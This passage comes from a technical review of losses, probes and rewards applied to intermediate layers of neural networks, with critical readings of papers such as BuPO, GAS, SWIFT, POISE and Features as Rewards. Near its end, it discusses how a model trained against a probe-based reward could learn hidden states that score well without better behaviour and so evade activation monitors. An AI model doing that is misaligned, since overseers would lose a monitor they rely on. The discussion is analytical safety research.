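where w_j is the row of W for token j. The loss pulls h(l) towards the row of the answer and away from the rows of its competitors. It does not reward anything else that the hidden state might contain.

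Training an intermediate layer to predict the final answer can interfere with its other functions. A layer a third of the way up may hold an intermediate result that higher layers need to finish a calculation, or information that later positions will retrieve through attention. The residual stream has limited room, so an early guess at the answer competes with both. An intermediate loss with a different target, such as the features of an image encoder, doesn't force an early answer, but it also uses some of the layer's capacity.

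### Intermediate DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response, and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline.

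*Intermediate direct preference optimization* (Kojima, 2024) computes the DPO loss from the hidden states of selected layers, using one shared output matrix, and averages the results. The training loss is 0.9 times the ordinary DPO loss plus 0.1 times this average. Kojima trained a 32-layer Mistral 7B model this way and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of other models on 40 test prompts.

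The model won 21 of its 40 comparisons with ordinary DPO, or 52.5 percent. Kojima attributes this result to a loss at layer 22 in the abstract, but to losses at layers 11 and 22 together in the results section. Some of the other 19 comparisons may have been ties. If four were, the same proportion as in this model's comparison with the starting model, it won 21 and lost 15. Even then, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the intermediate loss helped.

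The comparisons between layers have the same problem. These are the results against the starting model, converted to numbers of prompts:

| Layers with an intermediate loss | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21 | 11 | 8 |
| 16 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 22 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| 11 and 22 | 27 | 9 | 4 |
| 16 and 22 | 27 | 9 | 4 |
| 30 and 31 | 26 | 9 | 5 |

Kojima concludes that a loss nearer the output works better, that two layers work better than one, and that spread-out layers work better than neighbouring ones. The last conclusion depends on a single prompt. The table also cannot isolate the effect of the intermediate loss, because all six models were trained with ordinary DPO as well and the starting model was not.

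One measurement shows that the loss changed the network as intended. On 30 prompts, Kojima calculated how well each layer separated preferred from rejected responses when read through the output matrix. In the model with a loss at layer 22, the separation had a peak at that layer and was also higher at the output than in the ordinary DPO model.

### Bottom-up Policy Optimization

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, provide much stronger evidence, from reinforcement learning on mathematical problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model's policy is its next-token distribution. Tan and colleagues define an internal policy for every layer:

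π_l(next token) = softmax(W · h(l))

This is the logit lens without its normalisation step. They then train an internal policy much as developers usually train the whole model.

Their starting point is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, eight in these experiments. Response i receives a reward R_i for correctness, and its advantage compares that reward with the rest of the group:

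A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

The internal version maximises the following quantity, averaged over all tokens of all responses:

min( ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A_i )

ρ = π_l(token) / π_l,old(token)

The ratio ρ measures how much the layer's probability for a token has changed since the model wrote the responses. Raising the probability of tokens in a response with an above-average reward increases the objective only until ρ reaches 1.2, and lowering it for a below-average response helps only until ρ falls to 0.8. This clipping prevents large changes in these probabilities. GRPO uses the same formula with the whole model's policy instead of the layer's.

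The whole model generates the responses, even when the loss applies to an internal policy. Layer 6, for example, learns to favour tokens from successful solutions generated by all 36 layers.

Bottom-up Policy Optimization (BuPO) trains only the internal policy for the first 20 or 30 steps and then switches to ordinary GRPO, rather than adding the two losses. The first phase updates the output matrix and the lower layers but leaves the layers above the chosen one unchanged.

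Tan and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models with 36 layers each and two OctoThinker models, which are versions of Llama with additional training. The table shows average scores on four sets of mathematical problems, with the trained layer and its relative depth in brackets:

| Model | GRPO alone | Low layer | Middle or upper-intermediate layer | Layer near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1 | 58.5 (6, 17%) | 58.0 (26, 72%) | 58.3 (35, 97%) |
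| Qwen3 8B | 64.2 | 66.4 (6, 17%) | 53.6 (21, 58%) | 60.7 (35, 97%) |
| OctoThinker 3B | 18.6 | 4.4 (6, 21%) | 6.9 (16, 57%) | 19.6 (26, 93%) |
| OctoThinker 8B | 24.1 | 4.3 (6, 19%) | 4.0 (16, 50%) | 27.8 (30, 94%) |

The best layer beat GRPO in every model, but it was never in the upper-intermediate range. All four models also had a test between 50 and 72 percent depth. It helped in one of them and lowered the score by 11 to 20 points in the other three. (Elsewhere in the paper, Tan and colleagues number the two best OctoThinker layers 27 and 31, which would put them slightly higher still.)

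One rule for choosing a layer in advance is to compare the entropy of the next-token distribution before and after each feed-forward step, then select the last layer where entropy rises. This rule picked the best of the three tested layers in all four models. It took about 209 seconds for Qwen3 4B, compared with 13 hours for the training run. In Qwen3, the rise ends after layer 6. In the Llama-based models, it continues almost to the top, which would explain why the best layer is at such a different depth.

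BuPO's gains over GRPO hold across three random seeds, averaging 3.8 and 2.5 points for the Qwen models and 2.0 and 3.6 for the OctoThinker models. The 2.0 is doubtful because it includes a score of 3.86 on one set of problems where the main results give 0.42. With the lower score, the gain would be about 1.1 points. On OctoThinker 8B, BuPO leads GRPO by 3.7 points but leads another algorithm, Reinforce++, which scored 26.4, by only 1.4.

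### How long the early phase can last

The length of the internal phase matters more than the choice of layer. With layer 6 of Qwen3 4B, 30 steps gave an average score of 58.5, 50 steps gave 42.1 and 70 steps gave 9.9. The untrained model scored 47.4, so 50 or 70 steps left the model worse than it started, even after the ordinary GRPO that followed.

In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues trained only the internal policy of layer 6. The layer's hidden states became more similar to those of the upper layers, which suggests that it was learning to produce their features early. The layer's predictions stayed close to those of the later layers at first, but with more training they diverged, and the whole model's perplexity got worse.

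We would expect this collapse if an early answer displaces other computation, but a mismatch between the two halves of the network could also cause it, even if layer 6 had plenty of room for both. During the internal phase, the layers above layer 6 receive inputs unlike those they trained on and cannot adapt. The output matrix also changes to suit layer 6. Training with both losses at once could help separate these explanations, since the upper layers could then adapt.

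A control run on two models makes the source of BuPO's improvement less certain. Tan and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with a learning rate ten times lower above layer 6. On Qwen3 4B, this scored 58.1, almost the same as BuPO's 58.5, so most of the gain in that model may come from training the lower layers more than the upper ones. The same control scored 18.0 on OctoThinker 3B, below plain GRPO, so this explanation doesn't cover both models.

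The other control restored the normalisation step to the internal policy. Average scores fell from 58.5 to 56.8 in Qwen3 4B and from 66.4 to 64.0 in Qwen3 8B, where GRPO alone had reached 64.2. The benefit therefore depends on how the internal policy is computed from the layer's output. The gains do not imply that the last layer lacked information about correctness, since the reward came from checking final answers.

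*Echo-LoRA* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has a related aim but passes information down the network instead of moving the loss. It averages hidden states from the fifth to the eighth layers from the top and feeds a transformed version into small trainable modules in layers 4 to 7. The connection is used only during training. The method raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on eight commonsense tests from 84.7 to 87.5 percent. Taking the signal from shallow layers instead gave 86.2 percent, so a little under half of the gain depended on using upper layers. The ablation does not include a version that takes the signal from the last layer.

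### Safety losses on hidden states

An intermediate loss can also target the hidden states themselves, without asking them to predict anything. Circuit breakers, a safety method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tune a model on two sets of text. On harmful text, the loss penalises similarity between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original. On ordinary text, it penalises any difference from the original:

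L_harmful = max(0, cos(h(l), h_orig(l)))

L_ordinary = ‖h(l) − h_orig(l)‖

The loss aims to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful output, whatever wording triggered them. It does not push the layer towards an early answer, and its second term explicitly protects the layer's other functions. This protection covers only the functions that the ordinary text uses, so that text must be chosen well. Unlike a reward, the loss trains the model to leave certain states but does not rank good responses.

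### A generation loss at half depth

Multimodal models offer a clearer test of where to apply a loss, because text prediction may leave visual information without direct supervision. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generation as Auxiliary Supervision Enhancing Visual Understanding at Zero Inference Overhead*, add such supervision to models that answer questions about images. Their method, GAS, splits the network at layer 14 of 28. The original upper layers continue to predict text. A second set of upper layers, which starts as a copy, learns to predict the embeddings of a target image, such as an edited picture or a segmentation mask. The loss for N embeddings is

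L_gen = (1/N) Σ_i (1 − cos(ẑ_i, z_i))

where ẑ_i is the predicted embedding and z_i the correct one. Its gradients reach the 14 shared layers but not the upper layers that produce text. Developers discard the second branch after training, so the final model costs no more to run. Training takes about 12 percent more computing time.

The ablations used a 2-billion-parameter model and an average over a broad set of visual tests:

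| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text loss only | 47.25 |
| Text loss only, 11% more data | 47.73 |
| Generation loss through all shared layers | 46.00 |
| Generation branch from layer 8 | 47.06 |
| Generation branch from layer 14 | 47.85 |
| Generation branch from layer 14, loss weight raised gradually | 48.25 |
| Generation branch from layer 20 | 47.25 |

Sending the generation loss through the same upper layers as the text loss made the model worse, which is good evidence that the two objectives conflict near the top. Splitting the network avoided the conflict, and halfway up was the best of the three places to split. Splitting at layer 20, at 71 percent depth, gave no improvement over text alone.

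The gains are small, though. The full method beat the model with extra text training by half a point. It scored 1.8 points below the plain baseline on counting and spatial tasks, where the researchers expected fine visual detail to help. In the larger 4-billion-parameter model, GAS scored higher than its baseline on 10 of 16 benchmarks and lower on 5.

Guo and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states of the image tokens. The models with and without GAS were about equally good at recognising what an image shows. The model with GAS was better from layer 8 onwards at identifying the region a phrase refers to, and its lead widened towards the top layers. The loss at layer 14 therefore also improved features in the layers above it, which receive none of its gradient but build on layer 14's output.

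### Visual alignment in robot policies

Fine-tuning can also damage information that a model already has. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) studied this in OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a vision-language model. A linear probe on the model's visual features classified 79.9 percent of test images correctly before ordinary fine-tuning on robot movements and 77.5 percent after.

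To prevent this, they added a loss that keeps the hidden states of image patches close to the features of a separate, frozen image encoder, the teacher:

L_align = −(1/k) Σ_j cos(P(h_j), z_j)

Here k is the number of patches, h_j is the policy's hidden state for patch j, z_j is the teacher's feature vector, and P is a small network that converts one vector to the size of the other. With this loss, probe accuracy rose to 82.1 percent. Keeping P frozen worked better than training it. Kachaev and colleagues think a trainable P can learn to imitate the teacher by itself, leaving the policy's hidden states unchanged.

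They compared three depths on tasks with changes the policy had not seen in training. The scores are average success rates, and the first row averages the published results for the individual tests:

| Layers aligned | New objects and instructions | New visual appearance | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Early | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
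| Late | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The middle layers did best in every column, but their advantage over the late layers was statistically significant only for new objects and instructions. The result fits the view that middle layers connect words to what is in the image while later ones specialise in movements. Like GAS, it favours a visual loss near the middle over one close to the output. The teacher supplied the missing information here, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy's own middle layers had retained it.

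### A best layer that moves during training

In all these experiments, the researchers applied the loss at a fixed layer. Hu and colleagues question this practice in diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually transforming noise. Developers often speed up the training of these models with REPA, a loss that aligns the hidden states of one fixed layer with the features of a frozen image encoder.

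Hu and colleagues trained a 12-layer model without REPA and saved it after 100,000 and 200,000 steps. From each saved version, they trained for another 25,000 steps with the alignment loss at a single layer. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better:

| Layer with the alignment loss | Starting from step 100,000 | Starting from step 200,000 |
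|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.1 | 71.3 |
| 9 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| 12 | 80.9 | 75.0 |

The ranking of the three layers reversed completely during training, with the last layer going from best to worst. Hu and colleagues suggest that a loss high in the network first helps many layers learn what objects look like, and that a loss lower down then leaves more layers free to work on fine detail. The drawback of intermediate supervision appears here too, but it depends on the stage of training.

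They also developed a way to follow the best layer without repeated experiments. Let g be the gradient of the main loss at a layer's hidden states and a the gradient of the alignment loss there. A small step of size η against a changes the main loss by approximately

−η ⟨g, a⟩

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the alignment loss also improves the main task. If they point in opposite directions, it does harm. The researchers turn this into a score between −1 and 1, where E is the average over a batch of images:

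r = E[⟨g, a⟩] / E[‖g‖ · ‖a‖]

AdaREPA picks one layer at random for each training step, with higher-scoring layers more likely to be picked. In the 12-layer model, the most likely choice was layer 9 at first, then layer 4, and finally layer 2.

AdaREPA achieved better FID than fixed-layer REPA in models of four sizes, from 44.1 against 49.6 in the smallest to 7.2 against 7.8 in the largest. Much of this improvement may come from removing the loss from the deeper layers once it is no longer useful there. HASTE, an existing method that adds a second alignment loss and switches both off partway through training, achieved between 56 and 100 percent of AdaREPA's gain over REPA. It equaled or nearly equaled AdaREPA in the two largest models. BuPO's results also fit this explanation, since its internal loss helped only when it stopped early.

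### Hidden layers as training targets

Intermediate layers can also supply the target for a loss at the top. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) presents Bootleg, which uses such a loss to train image models without labels. A student network sees only part of an image, and a predictor uses the student's output to predict the hidden states that a teacher network computes for the missing patches. The teacher sees the whole image, and its weights are a running average of the student's.

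I-JEPA, an earlier method, uses only the teacher's last layer as the target. Bootleg uses several layers spread across the network (layers 1, 4, 8 and 12 in a 12-layer model). In the smallest model, this raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet from 52.4 to 70.4 percent. The probe reads the student's last layer, so the method is meant to put useful features there rather than find them in earlier layers.

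Lowe and colleagues justify their design with an information-bottleneck argument of their own. If the loss uses L target layers with D dimensions each, and M patches are missing, the predictor must produce L · M · D numbers. It receives only N · D′ numbers from the student, where N is the number of visible patches and D′ is the predictor's smaller width. Adding target layers increases this mismatch. The student must then compress the image more, which Lowe and colleagues argue is possible only if it understands the content well.

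The number of target values overstates how much more information the student has to pass on. By the data processing inequality, the teacher's deeper layers, taken across all patches, contain no information about the image that its first layer lacks. Adding target layers changes which features the loss rewards, and this may be the real benefit. A loss on layer 1 alone rewards accurate edges and colours, while a loss on layer 8 gives more weight to objects.

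The choice of target layers clearly mattered in some tests. With a stronger, attention-based probe, the smallest model reached 74.4 percent accuracy when its four target layers were spread out. Four consecutive layers gave 69.5 percent at the bottom of the network, 72.2 percent in the middle and 69.7 percent at the top, so neither the middle nor the top alone was the best source of targets.

How much the hidden targets add depends on the rest of the training method. Changing only the targets in I-JEPA raised accuracy from 62.3 to 69.3 percent. But with all of Bootleg's other changes, a version that used only the last layer as its target still reached 73.9 percent, half a point below the full method. These runs lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the data. The clearest advantage of hidden targets is stability in longer training. Over 1,200 epochs, the last-layer version got worse after about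 the first 200, while the version with several target layers kept improving.

### Moving strong features to the output

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an image model to match images with captions. In its largest version, which has 50 layers, intermediate layers rivalled specialised models at tasks such as answering questions about images, detecting objects and estimating depth. The last layer was much worse at many of these tasks, so they retrained the network to make the intermediate features appear at its output.

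Their explanation resembles the broader version of premise 1. Matching an image to a caption requires a single summary of the image, and the top layers seem to specialise in building it. In a smaller model, about the last six layers did this. Changes that mainly helped the model fit its training objective, such as larger batches, did not improve its best intermediate features for object detection.

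To bring those features to the output, they removed the top three layers, connected layer 47 to a language model, and trained the combined system to predict text about images and videos. The loss is computed at the language model's output, and its gradients pass down into the image model. After this training, the image model's new final layer was its best in every category of language task they tested, including locating objects from a description, a task absent from the training data.

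The starting layer still mattered after fine-tuning. In a shorter test, connecting layer 47 gave an average score of 78.1, against 76.9 for layer 41 and 75.9 for layer 50, the original last layer. Nearly all of the difference between layers 47 and 50 came from reading documents and charts, where they scored 65.9 and 56.6. On image captions, layer 50 was slightly better. Fine-tuning did not fully correct the last layer's weakness on tasks unlike its pretraining, at least with 20 million examples.

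One could build a reward model the same way, by dropping a few top layers and fine-tuning the rest with a standard reward head. The successful cut here was at 94 percent depth, above the upper-intermediate range.

### Hidden Decoding and the case for leaving intermediate steps alone

*Hidden Decoding at Scale* (WeChat AI Team, 2026) provides a counterexample to the general idea of supervising intermediate computation. Hidden Decoding gives a language model more computation per token without adding layers. It replaces each token with n copies, called streams, each with its own embedding. With two streams, the text "A B" becomes the sequence A₁ A₂ B₁ B₂. The model predicts B from A₂ only. No loss is applied at A₁, but later positions can use its hidden states through attention.

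Streams are extra positions in the sequence, and each one passes through all the layers. A loss on A₁ would therefore also apply to the last layer, but at an additional position. The experiment tests whether intermediate steps should have to predict the answer, but not which depth is best for a loss.

The team compared the options in a model with 6 billion parameters:

| Version | Next-token loss | MMLU | ARC-C |
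|---|---|---|---|
| No extra streams | 1.908 | 53.4 | 68.7 |
| Two streams, loss on both | 1.880 | 55.5 | 65.8 |
| Two streams, outputs added together | 1.877 | 55.6 | 71.9 |
| Two streams, loss on the final one only | 1.874 | 56.5 | 74.3 |

Supervising only the final stream gave the best results, including on two Chinese-language tests that the table omits, though most of the differences are small. Supervising both streams still achieved about four fifths of the improvement in next-token loss. On ARC-C, a set of science questions, it did worse than the model without extra streams, while final-stream supervision gained almost 6 points.

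Even when the loss excludes the first stream, gradients reach that stream through attention, a route Rofin and colleagues call pre-caching. These gradients train the stream to hold information that helps later predictions, without requiring it to make a prediction itself.

In an 8-billion-parameter model with eight streams, the earlier streams appear to use this freedom. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* applied the output matrix to them and found that the most likely token differed from the final stream's choice in up to about 63 percent of cases. Several earlier streams also gave less certain predictions, with entropies above 3 bits compared with 2.1 bits for the final stream. A next-token loss on every stream would push all eight toward a confident prediction.

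## Rewards and value estimates read from hidden states

Developers can use hidden states to train a model without applying a loss to them. A readout turns the states into a score, which developers use to pick the best of several answers or as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the loss is still applied at the output. If premise 4 is right, scores read from upper-intermediate layers should work better than those from the last layer. Several recent systems get good results from hidden-state scores, but their layer comparisons show mostly small differences, and some of the systems read the last layer. A policy trained on such a score might also learn to produce hidden states that score well without giving better answers.

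### Ranking finished answers

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same question and a reward model picks one. The reward model is usually another large language model that has to read every answer from the beginning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, replace it with a readout of the hidden states that the first model computed while writing. Their method, SWIFT, joins the hidden states of all layers at token t into one long vector h_t and computes two numbers from it:

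g_t = σ(u · h_t + c)

r_t = w · h_t + b

Here r_t is a reward for the token, and the gate g_t, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the token counts. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

For Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors u and w have about 270,000 entries in total. SWIFT learns them from 6,000 questions, each with eight answers labelled right or wrong.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 47.2 percent of the time with a single answer and 62.6 percent when SWIFT chose among 64 answers. Skywork-Reward, a text-based reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, reached 53.4 percent, but SWIFT had trained on the same kind of problem and on the same model's answers. A fairer comparison is with EurusRM 7B, a text-based reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on this data. Averaged over three language models and three numbers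 of candidate answers, EurusRM scored 51.1 percent on MATH and SWIFT scored 57.5 percent. On the easier GSM8K problems, they were almost equal, with 88.4 percent for EurusRM and 89.0 percent for SWIFT.

SWIFT averaged 74.5 percent on three sets of mathematical problems using only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 74.6 percent using all the layers. The lower half of the network therefore adds almost nothing. But the smaller set includes the last layer along with three upper-intermediate ones, so this result can't separate the last layer's contribution from theirs.

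A version of SWIFT for models whose hidden states are not public comes closer to testing the last layer alone. It uses only the logits. These are a linear function of the normalised final hidden state, so a linear readout of the logits can in principle compute the same scores as a linear readout of that state. This version averaged 52.8 percent on MATH, 4.7 points below SWIFT with all layers. The gap suggests that lower layers help a linear readout, although logits also differ from hidden states in scale and dimension, which can affect training.

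Guo and colleagues also found that a linear classifier at any layer of Llama 3.1 8B could predict with about 80 percent accuracy whether a MATH solution was correct. Such a classifier can succeed partly by recognising hard problems, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same problem. The similar accuracy across layers therefore doesn't show that depth is irrelevant to that choice.

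*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trains and tests its readout by comparing solutions to the same problem. It takes one hidden state from the end of each reasoning step, by default from the last layer. A two-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters combines information across steps, and a linear head turns the averaged outputs into a score. Training applies the pairwise loss of a standard reward head to every pair of correct and incorrect solutions to a problem. Recognising hard problems therefore does not reduce the loss.

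Li and Zhu tested HSRM with four sizes of Qwen3 on four mathematical benchmarks. HSRM matched or beat a text-based verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations of model size and benchmark, but one with 7 billion parameters still did better on the harder benchmarks.

They also varied the layer on GSM8K. Many layers worked, the upper part of the network was generally best, and the last layer was competitive without always winning. For Qwen3 1.7B, they compared the last layer with the top four layers joined together:

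| Hidden states | Accuracy, best of 8 | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, final step only | 86.1% ± 0.4 | 0.691 ± 0.005 |
| Last layer, all steps | 86.3% ± 1.1 | 0.714 ± 0.018 |
| Top four layers, all steps | 86.9% ± 0.7 | 0.724 ± 0.009 |

The ranges are standard deviations across training runs, and the gain from the extra layers falls within them. All but the lowest of these layers are above the upper-intermediate range, so the experiment mostly compares layers near the top of the network with each other.

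The choice of tokens mattered much more in one test with Qwen3, which can write a long deliberation before its answer. When HSRM read only the answer, the AUROC within problems rose from 0.672 to 0.884 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.669 to 0.736 for Qwen3 1.7B. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the deliberation often reflect a wrong hypothesis that the model later corrects.

### Estimating value from the policy's own states

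Hidden states can also support reinforcement learning without supplying the reward. To compute a response's advantage, most algorithms subtract a baseline b from its reward. A good baseline is close to the value of the prompt, meaning the average reward that the current policy would earn on it. GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, which requires several responses per prompt and leaves room for fewer prompts in each batch. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show what this costs. If a batch has B responses in total and m per prompt, the variance of the gradient is

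(1/B) · V_within + (m/B) · V_between

where V_within comes from differences between responses to the same prompt and V_between from differences between prompts. For a given baseline, more responses per prompt make the second term larger.

The POISE method needs only two responses per prompt and predicts the value by linear regression. The regression's inputs are hidden states from one layer, averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten of the reasoning, and the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions.

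Predicting a response's baseline from its own hidden states can remove the training signal. If the regression predicted 1 for every correct response and 0 for every incorrect one, the advantage would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing. POISE therefore computes each response's baseline from the hidden states of the other response. When Choi and colleagues used a response's own states instead, Qwen3 4B averaged 40.7 percent on seven mathematical tests, compared with 50.1 percent with the full method.

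They tried every second layer of Qwen3 4B, from layer 1 to layer 35 of 36. The correlation between predicted and measured values ranged only from 0.807 at layer 1 to 0.834 at layer 19, which they chose. The average error was lowest at layer 33. Depth hardly matters here, perhaps partly because the sweep seems to have kept the entropy features at every layer. These features come from the model's output and reach a correlation of 0.780 on their own, so even the layer 1 regression had information from the top of the network.

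POISE averaged 58.1 percent on 17 benchmarks with Qwen3 4B, compared with 56.8 percent for DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO. With OLMo 3 7B, POISE averaged 49.9 percent and DAPO 48.0 percent. PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model as large as the policy to estimate values, scored slightly lower than POISE, with 57.2 percent for Qwen3 4B and 49.3 percent for OLMo 3 7B.

### Features as Rewards

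In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to supply the reward itself. They wanted Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. A stronger model with web search can check claims, but doing so throughout training is expensive, so they used one to label data for the probes and then trained Gemma on the probes' scores.

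The data came from Gemma's answers to about 21,000 factual prompts, each answered four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up. It found support for 65 percent, no support for 23 percent and too little information to decide on the rest. Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the intended claim.

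The researchers trained four probes on these labels:

| Probe | What it predicts | Layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | 20 and 30 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error | 20 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | 20 and 30 |

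Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, so these layers are at 42 and 63 percent depth, and only the deeper one is in the upper-intermediate range. The localisation probe is a small transformer. The other three probes use attention with learned queries to form a weighted average of the hidden states in a passage. A probe that reads two layers treats the states from the second layer as additional tokens.

Each step of reinforcement learning then works as follows:

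1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes these answers. The first two probes read the copy's hidden states and flag claims that they give at least a 70 percent chance of being unsupported.
3. In a separate context, the policy is asked about each flagged claim and writes 32 responses, each of which maintains, corrects or retracts it.
4. The frozen copy processes the responses, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.
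5. The algorithm raises the probability of responses that score above the average for the same claim.

The probe's score counts only if frozen Gemma, prompted to act as a judge, finds the response readable and specific. Unreadable responses get −0.2 and vague ones get 0. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections but less useful, so the researchers multiplied their scores by 0.65. They also subtracted a penalty λ from these scores, which grows whenever retractions make up more than 40 percent of the responses:

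λ ← λ + 0.2 · (share of retractions − 0.4)

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. This reduction depends on running the probes at test time too. They flag claims while the model writes, and the model produces 32 responses to each flagged claim. The system finds the most common action among the 32 and inserts the highest-scoring response with that action into the text.

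The published rates imply that, of every 100 hallucinations the original model produces, training alone removes 10. Inserting corrections and retractions reduces hallucinations in the rest of the answer, which removes another 35. The probes flag 56 percent of the remaining 55, or about 31. The model fixes 22 percent of these and properly retracts 36 percent, about 18 in total. It also makes some correct claims wrong after the probes flag them by mistake, so this last stage removes a net 13 hallucinations and leaves 42.

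Much of the reduction does not depend on training the policy. The original Gemma, with the same probes and its own corrections inserted, had about 31 percent fewer hallucinations. But it properly fixed or retracted only about 21 percent of the hallucinations that the probes caught, compared with 58 percent for the full system, which added training and best-of-32 sampling.

The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so its own 10 percent reduction did not come from claiming less. Inserting corrections lowered the number to 59.1. Results on standard benchmarks were similar, apart from a 2-point drop on MMLU. The same Gemini pipeline labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would not show up in the score. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to address this.

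Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. When the researchers sampled 256 responses per claim from the original model, choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate almost 15 points higher than choosing by Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. Part of this gap may reflect training, because the correction probe alone had almost 490,000 labelled examples and Gemma had none. The comparison also gives no reason to prefer layers 20 and 30 to the last layer.

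### Evidence for late layers

Evidence from three other studies of reward and preference favours layers near the output. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of pairs of responses at each layer. Pairs with the same preference label had more similar states than pairs in which one response was preferred and the other rejected, and the gap widened with depth. The comparison measures average similarity, not how much preference information a readout can decode, but it gives no sign that this information fades near the output.

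The R2M system uses the hidden states of the policy's last layer. It adds an attention step to an ordinary text-based reward model, between the model's final vector and its scoring head. The final vector supplies the query, and the policy's last-layer states at all tokens supply the keys and values. R2M mixes the attention output with the original vector and gives the attention output more weight as training proceeds. After every policy update, it retrains only the attention step and the scoring head.

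When Llama 3 8B was trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO, R2M raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4 to 34.5 percent. Retraining only the head, without the policy's hidden states, gave 31.0 percent. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4 percent, so the gain depends on what the states contain, not just on the added parameters.

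Nadaf also used the final head's direction w to measure the depth at which a preference forms in the two reward models. For each pair of responses, Nadaf recorded where the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores first reached half its final value. Across four categories of response pairs, the average depth was 90 to 93 percent in Skywork-Reward and 64 to 78 percent in ArmoRM.

These depths show where the preference appears along w, which developers trained to read the last layer. A new readout might find the preference at an earlier layer in a different direction, just as a corrected logit lens finds the next token earlier than the plain one. The ArmoRM figures are less certain than the Skywork ones because the depth varied a lot between pairs, with standard deviations of 22 to 34 points, and because the library by default represents ArmoRM's 19 scores by the average of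 their directions. The Skywork result suggests that reusing an existing head at 70 percent depth would lose most of the signal, so a developer who moves the head to an earlier layer would have to retrain it.

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, read the last layer along with attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other. Their attention process reward model (APRM) averages these maps over the last few layers. It groups the tokens into a smaller number of clusters, treats the clusters as nodes in a graph whose connections come from the attention maps, and computes a score s from the graph. It has about 46 million parameters. In reinforcement learning, the score is added to the usual advantage:

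A_i = A_i(usual) + β · (s_i − mean(s))

The mean covers all responses to the same prompt, and β sets the weight of the internal score. APRM raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by an average of 2.9 points across the algorithms and models tested. Some individual gains depend on very few problems. For Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO, half of the 3.4-point average gain came from solving two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Average single-attempt accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

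Most of the information APRM needs to rank solutions seems to be available in the last-layer hidden states. In Qwen3 1.7B, APRM ranked solutions with 76.4 percent accuracy when trained without the loss that rewards lower scores for disturbed attention maps, and shuffling the maps changed this by only 0.3 points. With that loss, accuracy was 78.6 percent, and shuffling reduced it to 62.5 percent. Han and colleagues argue from this drop that APRM relies on attention structure, but the loss trains it to give lower scores when the maps are disturbed.

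### The objection to optimising against a readout

A probe that predicts bad behaviour is useful partly because nobody has trained the model to satisfy it. If developers use the probe as a reward, the model might learn to produce hidden states that the probe scores highly while behaving as before. The reward would then stop working, and developers would also lose the probe as a monitor, because its scores would improve when the behaviour had not. Prasad and colleagues discuss this problem and cite 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues on obfuscated activations, which evade monitors of this kind.

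The mathematics shows two ways in which training can raise the reward. Let r_θ(y) be the score that a readout gives response y when it reads the states of the policy π_θ itself, where θ stands for the policy's weights. The gradient of the average score is

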